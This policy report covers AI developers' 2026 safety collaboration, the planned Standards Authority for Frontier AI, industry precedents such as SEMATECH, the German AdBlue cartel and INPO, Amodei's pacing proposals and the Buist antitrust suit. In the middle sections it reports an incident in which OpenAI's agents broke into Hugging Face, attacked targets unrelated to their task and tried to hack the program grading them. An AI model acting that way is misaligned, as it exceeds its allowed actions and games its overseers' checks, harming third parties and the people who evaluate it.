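On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety, and said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver for it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The disclosure soon came up in an antitrust suit.

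Lehane gave few details, but the work seems to have centred on a new standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

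The companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A summary of The Information's reporting by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives its intended tasks:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before developers deploy a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made
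- certifying independent auditors.

These tasks go well beyond what the Forum does, because outsiders would check the developers' work. The planners had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them thought had too few resources.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are modelling the authority on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires nearly all of them to be members and a government agency oversees FINRA. Without government backing, an AI authority would be weaker, because it could not make a developer join or stop one from leaving when a test threatened to delay an important release.

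The plan would also give the authority power to decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need assessment. The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first assessments, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would hinder competitors, especially those who release their models openly and would have little say in writing the rules. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and politicians sometimes set one up mainly to answer public concern.

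The companies may also want firmer legal protection than Lehane suggested. In June, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take companies' data. The exemption would not cover an agreement about how fast to develop AI.

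### Whether any of this slowed development

No developer is known to have delayed a model because of the Forum or the 2025 exchange. Sharing a jailbreak does not oblige any developer to fix it before releasing a model, and the exchange tested models that had already been released.

Meserole's testimony contains some indirect evidence about whether Forum members have slowed development. In early 2025 researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. In early 2026 the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached 93%. Meserole used these figures to argue that AI was progressing as expected. If Forum members had slowed down together, their scores would probably have fallen well short of the forecast. But the forecast was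 made after the Forum was founded, so the comparison cannot show how fast members would have progressed without the Forum.

Shared safety work could speed up releases a little. A company that receives a rival's jailbreaks can fix its own model sooner, and may then release it sooner. This would fit Gan's finding that racing laboratories use part of any improvement in safety research to go faster. There is no direct evidence that Forum members have done so.

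The planned authority is more likely to cause delay, because outside tests take time. But under the reported plans, it would have no power to block a release. During tests before deployment, developers could still train their next model and perhaps use the current one internally.

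## Chipmakers, carmakers and nuclear operators that pooled their work

The Frontier Model Forum has existed only since 2023, which is too short a time to tell whether such collaboration leads AI developers to do more safety work. Companies in older industries have pooled research and safety work for decades. Some got more for their money, while others used their meetings to hold back a technology.

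### When cooperating firms do more research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. Research lowers a firm's production costs, but its rival obtains part of the result without paying. This part is the spillover. If it is 0.8, a discovery that saves its inventor $1 on every unit saves the rival 80 cents.

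If the spillover is above one half, firms that set their research budgets jointly but still compete for customers do more research than firms that decide alone, and they do less if it is below.

To see why, suppose one firm cuts its costs by $3 a unit, and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by $1.

- If the spillover is 0.8, the rival's costs fall by $2.40. The firms produce more, which lowers the price by $1.80. The rival therefore earns 60 cents more on each unit, so the discovery helps it.
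- If the spillover is 0.2, the rival's costs fall by only 60 cents, while the price falls by $1.20. The rival earns 60 cents less on each unit, so the discovery hurts it.

When firms decide together how much research to do, they consider its effect on each other, which a firm deciding alone ignores. They therefore do more research than they would alone when it helps the other firm, and less when it hurts.

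The difference can be large. Suppose a unit costs $100 to make before any research, the price is $200 minus $1 for every unit sold, and a firm has to spend *x*² dollars on research to cut its own costs by *x* dollars. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas then give these results:

| Spillover | Cost cut from each firm's own research, deciding alone | The same, deciding together | Price, deciding alone | Price, deciding together |
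|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $26 | $16 | $112 | $121 |
| 0.5 | $22 | $22 | $111 | $111 |
| 0.8 | $18 | $31 | $112 | $96 |

When the spillover is high, customers benefit too, because joint research brings the price down. They lose this benefit if the firms also agree on how much to sell. With a spillover of 0.8, research by firms that agree on both cuts each firm's costs by $38, the most of any arrangement, but the price rises to $116. A full merger may therefore help research while spreading the gains less widely.

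In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that spillovers are higher for general, early-stage research than for work on a particular product. If the same logic applies to AI safety, developers who set their safety budgets together would do more of the general work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. They might do less work on safeguards for their own products, especially safeguards that would have won customers from a rival.

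Sharing results is also different from agreeing to pay for research. Suppose the two firms raise the spillover from 0.2 to 1 by sharing everything, but each still sets its own budget. Each firm then does less research, because its rival gains as much from it as the firm that paid, and the saving from its own research falls from $26 to $14. Even with the rival's discoveries included, each firm's total saving drops from $32 to $29. If the firms share everything and also set their budgets together, the total saving is $80 each. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is closer to sharing with separate budgets, because each member still decides how much safety research to do.

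### SEMATECH and the cost of duplicated research

The best-known American test of these ideas is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 US chipmakers formed in 1987 and 1988, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Its members included Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments. Flamm and Wang report in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the US Defense Department agreed to pay half of a planned budget of $200 million a year, because officials considered a weak chip industry a security risk.

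Members paid according to their revenue and also lent staff. About a quarter of the consortium's more than 800 employees came from member companies, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*. Much of the work was on the machines and materials that all the members bought from suppliers, while they continued to compete over chips. The work led to common standards for connecting equipment and to more reliable machines, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

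Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, used company accounts to estimate how SEMATECH membership changed research spending. Spending should have risen if the consortium mainly committed its members to research that benefits everyone, and fallen if it mainly saved them from repeating one another's work. They found that members together cut their spending by roughly $300 million a year. They concluded that the consortium mostly reduced duplication, and that this was no reason for the government to subsidise it.

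Companies that pool their research can spend less and still make as much progress. If 14 companies each spend $10 million to solve the same problem, the industry spends $140 million. A joint project could find the answer for $10 million and share it with all 14, saving $130 million.

Sharing can lead to research that nobody would otherwise have done. Flamm and Wang give an example with two companies that need the same groundwork before each can develop its own product. Suppose the groundwork costs $30 million, and each product costs another $20 million and would earn $40 million. Neither company would go ahead alone, because it would lose $10 million. If they split the groundwork, each spends $35 million and makes a profit of $5 million.

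Flamm and Wang also found serious errors in the 1996 study. Only 6 of the 71 companies in its sample belonged to SEMATECH, and 12 had no direct part in making chips. One of its main estimates was that research spending fell by about 1 percentage point of sales, but this fall almost disappeared when Flamm and Wang reran the calculation with the original data. Another estimate, which gave larger companies more weight, held up at about 1.5 points. Their own results mostly point to a fall as well, but many are too imprecise to rule out no effect. SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending, though nobody knows by how much.

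The members, at least, thought the work was worth paying for. After federal funding ended in 1996, they contributed more than they had when the government was paying half.

If AI companies' safety budgets fell after they started to collaborate, it could therefore mean either that they had stopped repeating one another's work or that each was relying on the others to do it. Duplication is also more useful in safety testing than in chip research. A second solution to a manufacturing problem adds little, but a second laboratory that repeats a safety test may catch a danger that the first one missed.

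SEMATECH did not slow chip development, and from 1992 one of its main aims was to shorten the time between new generations of chip technology. It also turned away Japan's NEC, which had a factory in the United States, and began to work with foreign chipmakers only in 1995. A consortium of AI developers founded to keep one country ahead could easily speed up AI development in the same way.

### American carmakers and smog

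In the 1960s car exhaust caused about 60% of US air pollution, and the federal government encouraged carmakers to work together on reducing it. But in 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the suit accused the industry of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls as far back as 1953.

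The government charged that the carmakers had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from others, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). Private plaintiffs later based similar claims partly on a 1955 agreement in which the carmakers licensed their pollution-control patents to one another.

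Such an agreement can spread an invention quickly, but it also discourages companies from inventing. A carmaker that developed a better filter would have had to let its rivals use it, so it could not have gained much of an advantage. This resembles the case of two firms that share everything and set their own budgets. The carmakers had even less incentive to invent, because a filter adds to the cost of a car and mainly benefits people other than the buyer.

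The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from exchanging confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, as Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) explains.

The case is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and because the case was settled, no court heard the government's evidence. The plaintiffs in the private suits conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to the ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The agreement gave carmakers a reason to hold back, but it is uncertain how much sooner cleaner cars would have arrived without it.

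### German carmakers and small tanks

The second case is better documented, because the companies admitted their part in it. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers can remove most of them by spraying a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. But the fluid needs a tank, and a larger tank leaves less room for luggage.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about this system. The European Commission found in *Case AT.40178* (2021) that between June 2009 and October 2014 the three coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. In effect, they agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

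The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €372 million, or €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that the Commission had never before fined companies solely for agreeing to limit technical development. The Commission did not decide whether the cars had broken legal emissions limits.

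In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined European car sales, tank sizes and road tests from 2007 to 2018. They calculated that the average tank, at 16 litres, was about 13 litres too small to keep a car within the limit on the road. More than 70% of diesel cars exceeded the limit.

A small tank saved money and pleased buyers, so each company had a reason to fit one without any agreement. But a company that did so alone would have taken a greater risk. Alé-Chilet and colleagues describe how acting together could lower the expected penalty:

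- When regulators catch several companies at once, customers have fewer untainted brands to turn to, so each company loses less business. Governments may also hesitate to punish a whole industry.
- A company that breaks the rules itself is less likely to report a rival.
- A regulator that judges each car by comparing it with others will not notice a small tank if all the tanks are small.

They estimate that these effects lowered the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million. Carmakers and buyers gained from the agreement, but the extra pollution outweighed their gains. Overall, society was between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion worse off, and even the lower figure is well above the fine. The range is wide partly because nobody knows which tanks the companies would have chosen separately.

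AI developers could end up in a similar position if they wrote their own safety standards. If the leading laboratories all adopted the same weak test for dangerous capabilities, an official who compared the laboratories would see nothing unusual, and none of them would want to draw attention to a test it used itself.

The Commission saw no reason to pursue much of the carmakers' other joint work, including a common design for the filler neck, which lets drivers use any AdBlue pump, and joint software for controlling the dose, which each company adjusted to its own cars. The carmakers had also set minimum quality requirements for parts, which was acceptable because each company could demand more. This suggests judging an AI safety standard by whether companies still have the freedom and the incentive to be more careful than it requires. The carmakers' agreement on tanks removed that incentive.

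### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had recovered from a similar fault 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

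In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO collects reports of accidents and near misses and passes the lessons on to all its members, which addresses the failure to share such lessons before Three Mile Island.

INPO also inspects the plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other nuclear companies spends around two weeks at a plant, watches people work and grades its performance. INPO shares the grades within the industry but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes meetings at which INPO's president showed the grades to the chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers.

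Poor grades also cost companies money, because the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers them when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. Federal law gives the companies another reason to care about each other's plants. If an accident causes more damage than the operator's insurance covers, all the other reactor owners have to contribute, currently more than $100 million per reactor.

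By most measures, US nuclear plants became much safer after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. No commercial reactor in the country has melted down since the accident.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, after power companies sold about half of US reactors to owners that had to compete on price. That result supports Brundage's doubt that safety and commercial success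 always conflict.

Peer pressure has sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then denounced the company's managers to its directors, and its top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depends heavily on the regulator behind it. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage in the years it took to develop.

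### Why the nuclear case turned out better

Nuclear operators pressed their peers to be safer, while German carmakers pressed theirs to do less to clean exhaust fumes. A meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, so careful operators wanted careless ones to improve. Exhaust fumes mainly harmed people outside the car industry, and small tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid saved the carmakers money. Askell and colleagues' condition of shared downside was therefore strong for the nuclear operators and weak for the carmakers.

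Both industries had a regulator, so having one does not by itself explain the difference. The European Union set the limits for diesel cars but left enforcement to national governments, some of which had large car industries to protect. For most of the period, officials measured emissions only in laboratories, where some carmakers' software could recognise the test and clean the exhaust more thoroughly than on the road. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors at the plants and can shut a reactor down. INPO adds a second inspection by people who run such plants.

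AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' incentives. A serious accident at one laboratory could lead governments to restrict all of them, and a large enough catastrophe would harm every developer. Other harms, such as fraud committed with an AI model, fall mostly on outsiders, as car exhaust does. Collaboration is more likely to work as it did at INPO when a danger threatens all developers, and they may need outside pressure to deal with harms that fall mostly on others.

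Competition is a larger obstacle. In 1979 most US nuclear companies sold electricity in areas where they had no competitors, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets. Independent inspectors could reduce this problem, but they would have less hands-on experience with the newest models.

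Inspectors also need to know what to look for. INPO's teams visit plants whose designs change little over decades, and can compare each plant with dozens of similar ones. AI developers replace their best models within months, and nobody has yet shown how to control a system more capable than its makers. An AI version of INPO could check whether a company protects its models from theft, reports accidents and runs the tests it has promised, but it could not certify that the control problem had been solved.

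The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning would do some of the same kinds of work as INPO, including setting rules for reporting incidents. Government oversight and a link to insurance helped give INPO's criticism force. Under the reported plans, the new body would have no government oversight, and the companies have not announced any link to insurance.

None of these industries offers a precedent for slowing development together. INPO's members agreed to run their reactors more carefully, but they never agreed to build fewer or to build more slowly. AI developers who jointly limited their speed would be going further than the nuclear operators did, and would face greater risks under competition law.

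## The September 2026 call to slow down and the antitrust suit

In the summer of 2026, AI developers began to talk openly about slowing down together. By late September, four of them faced an antitrust suit over it, although it was unclear whether they had agreed on anything or whether any had slowed down.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools developers would need if they had to slow down. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

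The signatories wanted to slow development, not stop it. One of them, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". AI was already speeding up AI research, so developers could hold back and still progress faster than they had in July.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed people inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

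On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws joined in. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the laboratories to work together so that their rush did not end in catastrophe.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that, if unrestrained, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

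His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

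He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess models during training as well as afterwards. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
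2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter for the other two steps because a company has little reason to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

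### Why time would be useful now

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no laboratory paused. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI.

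He thinks current models provide rich evidence about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and spent that time on alignment.

Bostrom would delay any pause until a capable system exists, while Amodei wants to slow down beforehand. Who is right depends on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Amodei offers no measurement of this. If a more capable model fails in entirely new ways, some of the time gained by slowing down early will be wasted.

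### Support from rivals and refusal in Washington

According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman backed the proposal the same day and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) records that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours. They supported the general idea, but none of them announced a common limit on speed.

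On 14 September Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI did not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before acting. *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that its precautions are adequate, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. Its older safety rules focused mainly on finished models. On 15 September Chris Lehane disclosed OpenAI's joint safety work with Anthropic and Google.

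The US government was much less receptive. On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The next day Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

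AI companies nevertheless asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. In October the Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had already accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers (Fortune (2026)). When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The White House did accept at least one joint arrangement, an accord with the companies that it announced on 29 September.

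### What US antitrust law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes three stages in how a court might apply this prohibition to a joint slowdown.

The court asks whether there was an agreement. A company that decides alone to slow down does not violate section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

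If there was an agreement, the court usually judges it under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements are illegal per se, and a court condemns these without considering whether they did any good. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are another.

A joint slowdown looks much like a limit on output. If four bakeries agree to bake no more than 1,000 loaves a day each, customers have less bread to buy and pay more for it. If four AI developers agree not to release anything above a certain level of capability before next summer, they also hold back a product that customers want, so customers get a worse model for their money even if prices stay the same.

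Developers might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court described output limits among competitors as ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because college sports cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. AI developers would find this argument harder to make, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

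Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was beneficial, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that it was too dangerous in their profession.

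Amodei makes a similar argument for slowing down, that commercial competition leads companies to take risks with public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers could hardly rely on such leniency.

The ruling leaves more room for common safety standards than for a common limit on the speed of development. An agreed test for dangerous capabilities could benefit competition by helping customers compare models, while a speed limit has no such obvious benefit.

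### A credible pause is also evidence of an agreement

Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing when a model turns out to be dangerous. It works in five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
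4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers set in advance.

Suppose one laboratory finds that its new model can help an amateur design a dangerous virus. Stopping alone would cost it sales and would not prevent a rival from building a similar model a month later. If every laboratory stops, none of them loses its place. But each has to believe that the others really will stop, and the more binding the scheme is, the greater the legal risk:

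| Version of the scheme | What holds the pause together | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another company's product |
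| The laboratories sign an agreement with one another | Promises, notices, checks and penalties | High, because competitors have promised to restrict supply |
| Congress requires the pause | Law | Little or none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Rivals would trust the third version more than any other except a law. It would have a written commitment, a duty to notify the others, a way to verify that each developer had stopped and consequences for anyone who cheated. An antitrust lawyer would look for the same things, because they show who agreed, what they promised and how they enforced it. Members of an ordinary cartel try to hide such evidence, but AI developers would have to create it, since a secret pause would not reassure anyone.

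Developers might not need a formal agreement if they watch each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep pacing because each knows that the other would return to racing if it cheated. US law generally allows companies to respond to their rivals' visible conduct, as long as each decides independently. But developers first need a reason to expect restraint from one another, and when executives announce their intentions in public, it can be difficult to tell independent decisions from an agreement.

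### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They argue that a slowdown makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want an injunction and triple damages.

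Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan also reports that they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's disclosure confirmed that the companies were already working together.

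The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They cite Amodei, who wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman, who then said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they probably don't need to.

An agreement does not have to be secret or in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in letters that named all eight. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could form an illegal conspiracy by joining the plan, since each knew the others had received the same invitation. The *Buist* plaintiffs can argue that Amodei's essay was a similar invitation.

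The film distributors had changed their terms, but it is harder to say what the AI companies agreed to do. Altman promised to let in evaluators and described the safety cases OpenAI writes. Any company can do these things alone. The work Lehane disclosed was about safety, not speed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct. The Court has also long protected companies that lobby together for laws, even laws that would reduce competition, and much of Amodei's essay was an appeal to governments.

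To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement caused them a loss. If the companies have slowed down very little, they have a good defence in court, but their public promises look weaker.

The damages could be large even if the harm to each customer is small. If a jury found that the slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million before tripling and $360 million after. Felstead warns that the prospect of years in court can discourage collaboration that would turn out to be lawful. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even when federal agencies choose not to.

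The court does not appear to have ruled yet on any part of the case, including whether it can go to trial.

### Whether developers need a waiver

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), in which it asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. Several said existing law could distinguish real safety work from collusion, and one pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another favoured regulating AI directly, saying the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make it safe.

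The most common view was that companies need guidance. They can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One expert wanted the agencies to answer such requests promptly. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent the agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition, and worried that if they did, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too.

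Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also says that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) more bluntly calls the request for an exemption a "ruse", but proposes a way for the companies to hold safety talks.

Felstead agrees that AI companies should not receive a general exemption, but he wants a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and FTC could at least explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. By June the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and several submissions had asked them to protect safety work by AI laboratories. The agencies do not seem to have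 issued the guidelines, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

Part of this disagreement is about different kinds of collaboration. Existing law probably leaves enough room for developers to share jailbreaks or test each other's models, and guidance would make their lawyers more comfortable. But a letter from the Justice Department would not stop customers like the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing over a binding limit on speed, so companies that wanted real protection for such a limit would need Congress to act. The bill by Senators Banks and Schiff would not give them that protection, and a US waiver would not protect them from European competition law.

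### Whom a waiver would protect

Ferguson suspected that established companies want rules that make it hard for newcomers to enter, and permission to stop competing among themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

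Amodei had answered a similar charge before the September essay. In a post preserved by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would limit only the very best models and let developers who are behind catch up.

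This is a good answer as far as small challengers are concerned. If the four leaders stop improving their models for six months, a company that is six months behind can catch up and take their customers. A slowdown on its own weakens the leaders' position. It becomes profitable for them if other rules keep challengers out, such as mandatory audits that only large companies can afford. Ferguson's worry about combining a slowdown with such rules makes economic sense, but whether it applies depends on the exemptions in the final law.

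Customers could still lose, because they would wait longer for better models. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, does not deny that delay does harm. The argument for slowing down is that a lower risk of catastrophe is worth more than earlier access, but customers have no say in that judgement if the developers make it privately. A waiver with no public oversight would concentrate power, even if the developers decided wisely, because a few executives would decide together how soon everyone else gets more capable AI.

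### The November proposal

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which relies more on legislation than on an agreement among companies. It lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under such a law, government agencies could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

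The speed limit is the most specific proposal. It would require a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future frontier models, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

Suppose a company trains a significantly better model every 120 days, and each new model makes its researchers 50% more productive than the previous one did. If they can use the new model straight away, they do as much work in the next 120 days as they would have done in 180 days with the previous one. If they have to wait 60 days, they do only 150 days' worth, so the company loses half the gain from the new model. If they have to wait 90 days, it loses three quarters of the gain.

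The limit would have a larger effect if AI sped up development further. If new models came every 60 days, a 60-day wait would keep researchers one generation behind. But the limit restricts only the use of the new model in research. A company could still sell the model to customers and keep improving the next one with older models and human researchers.

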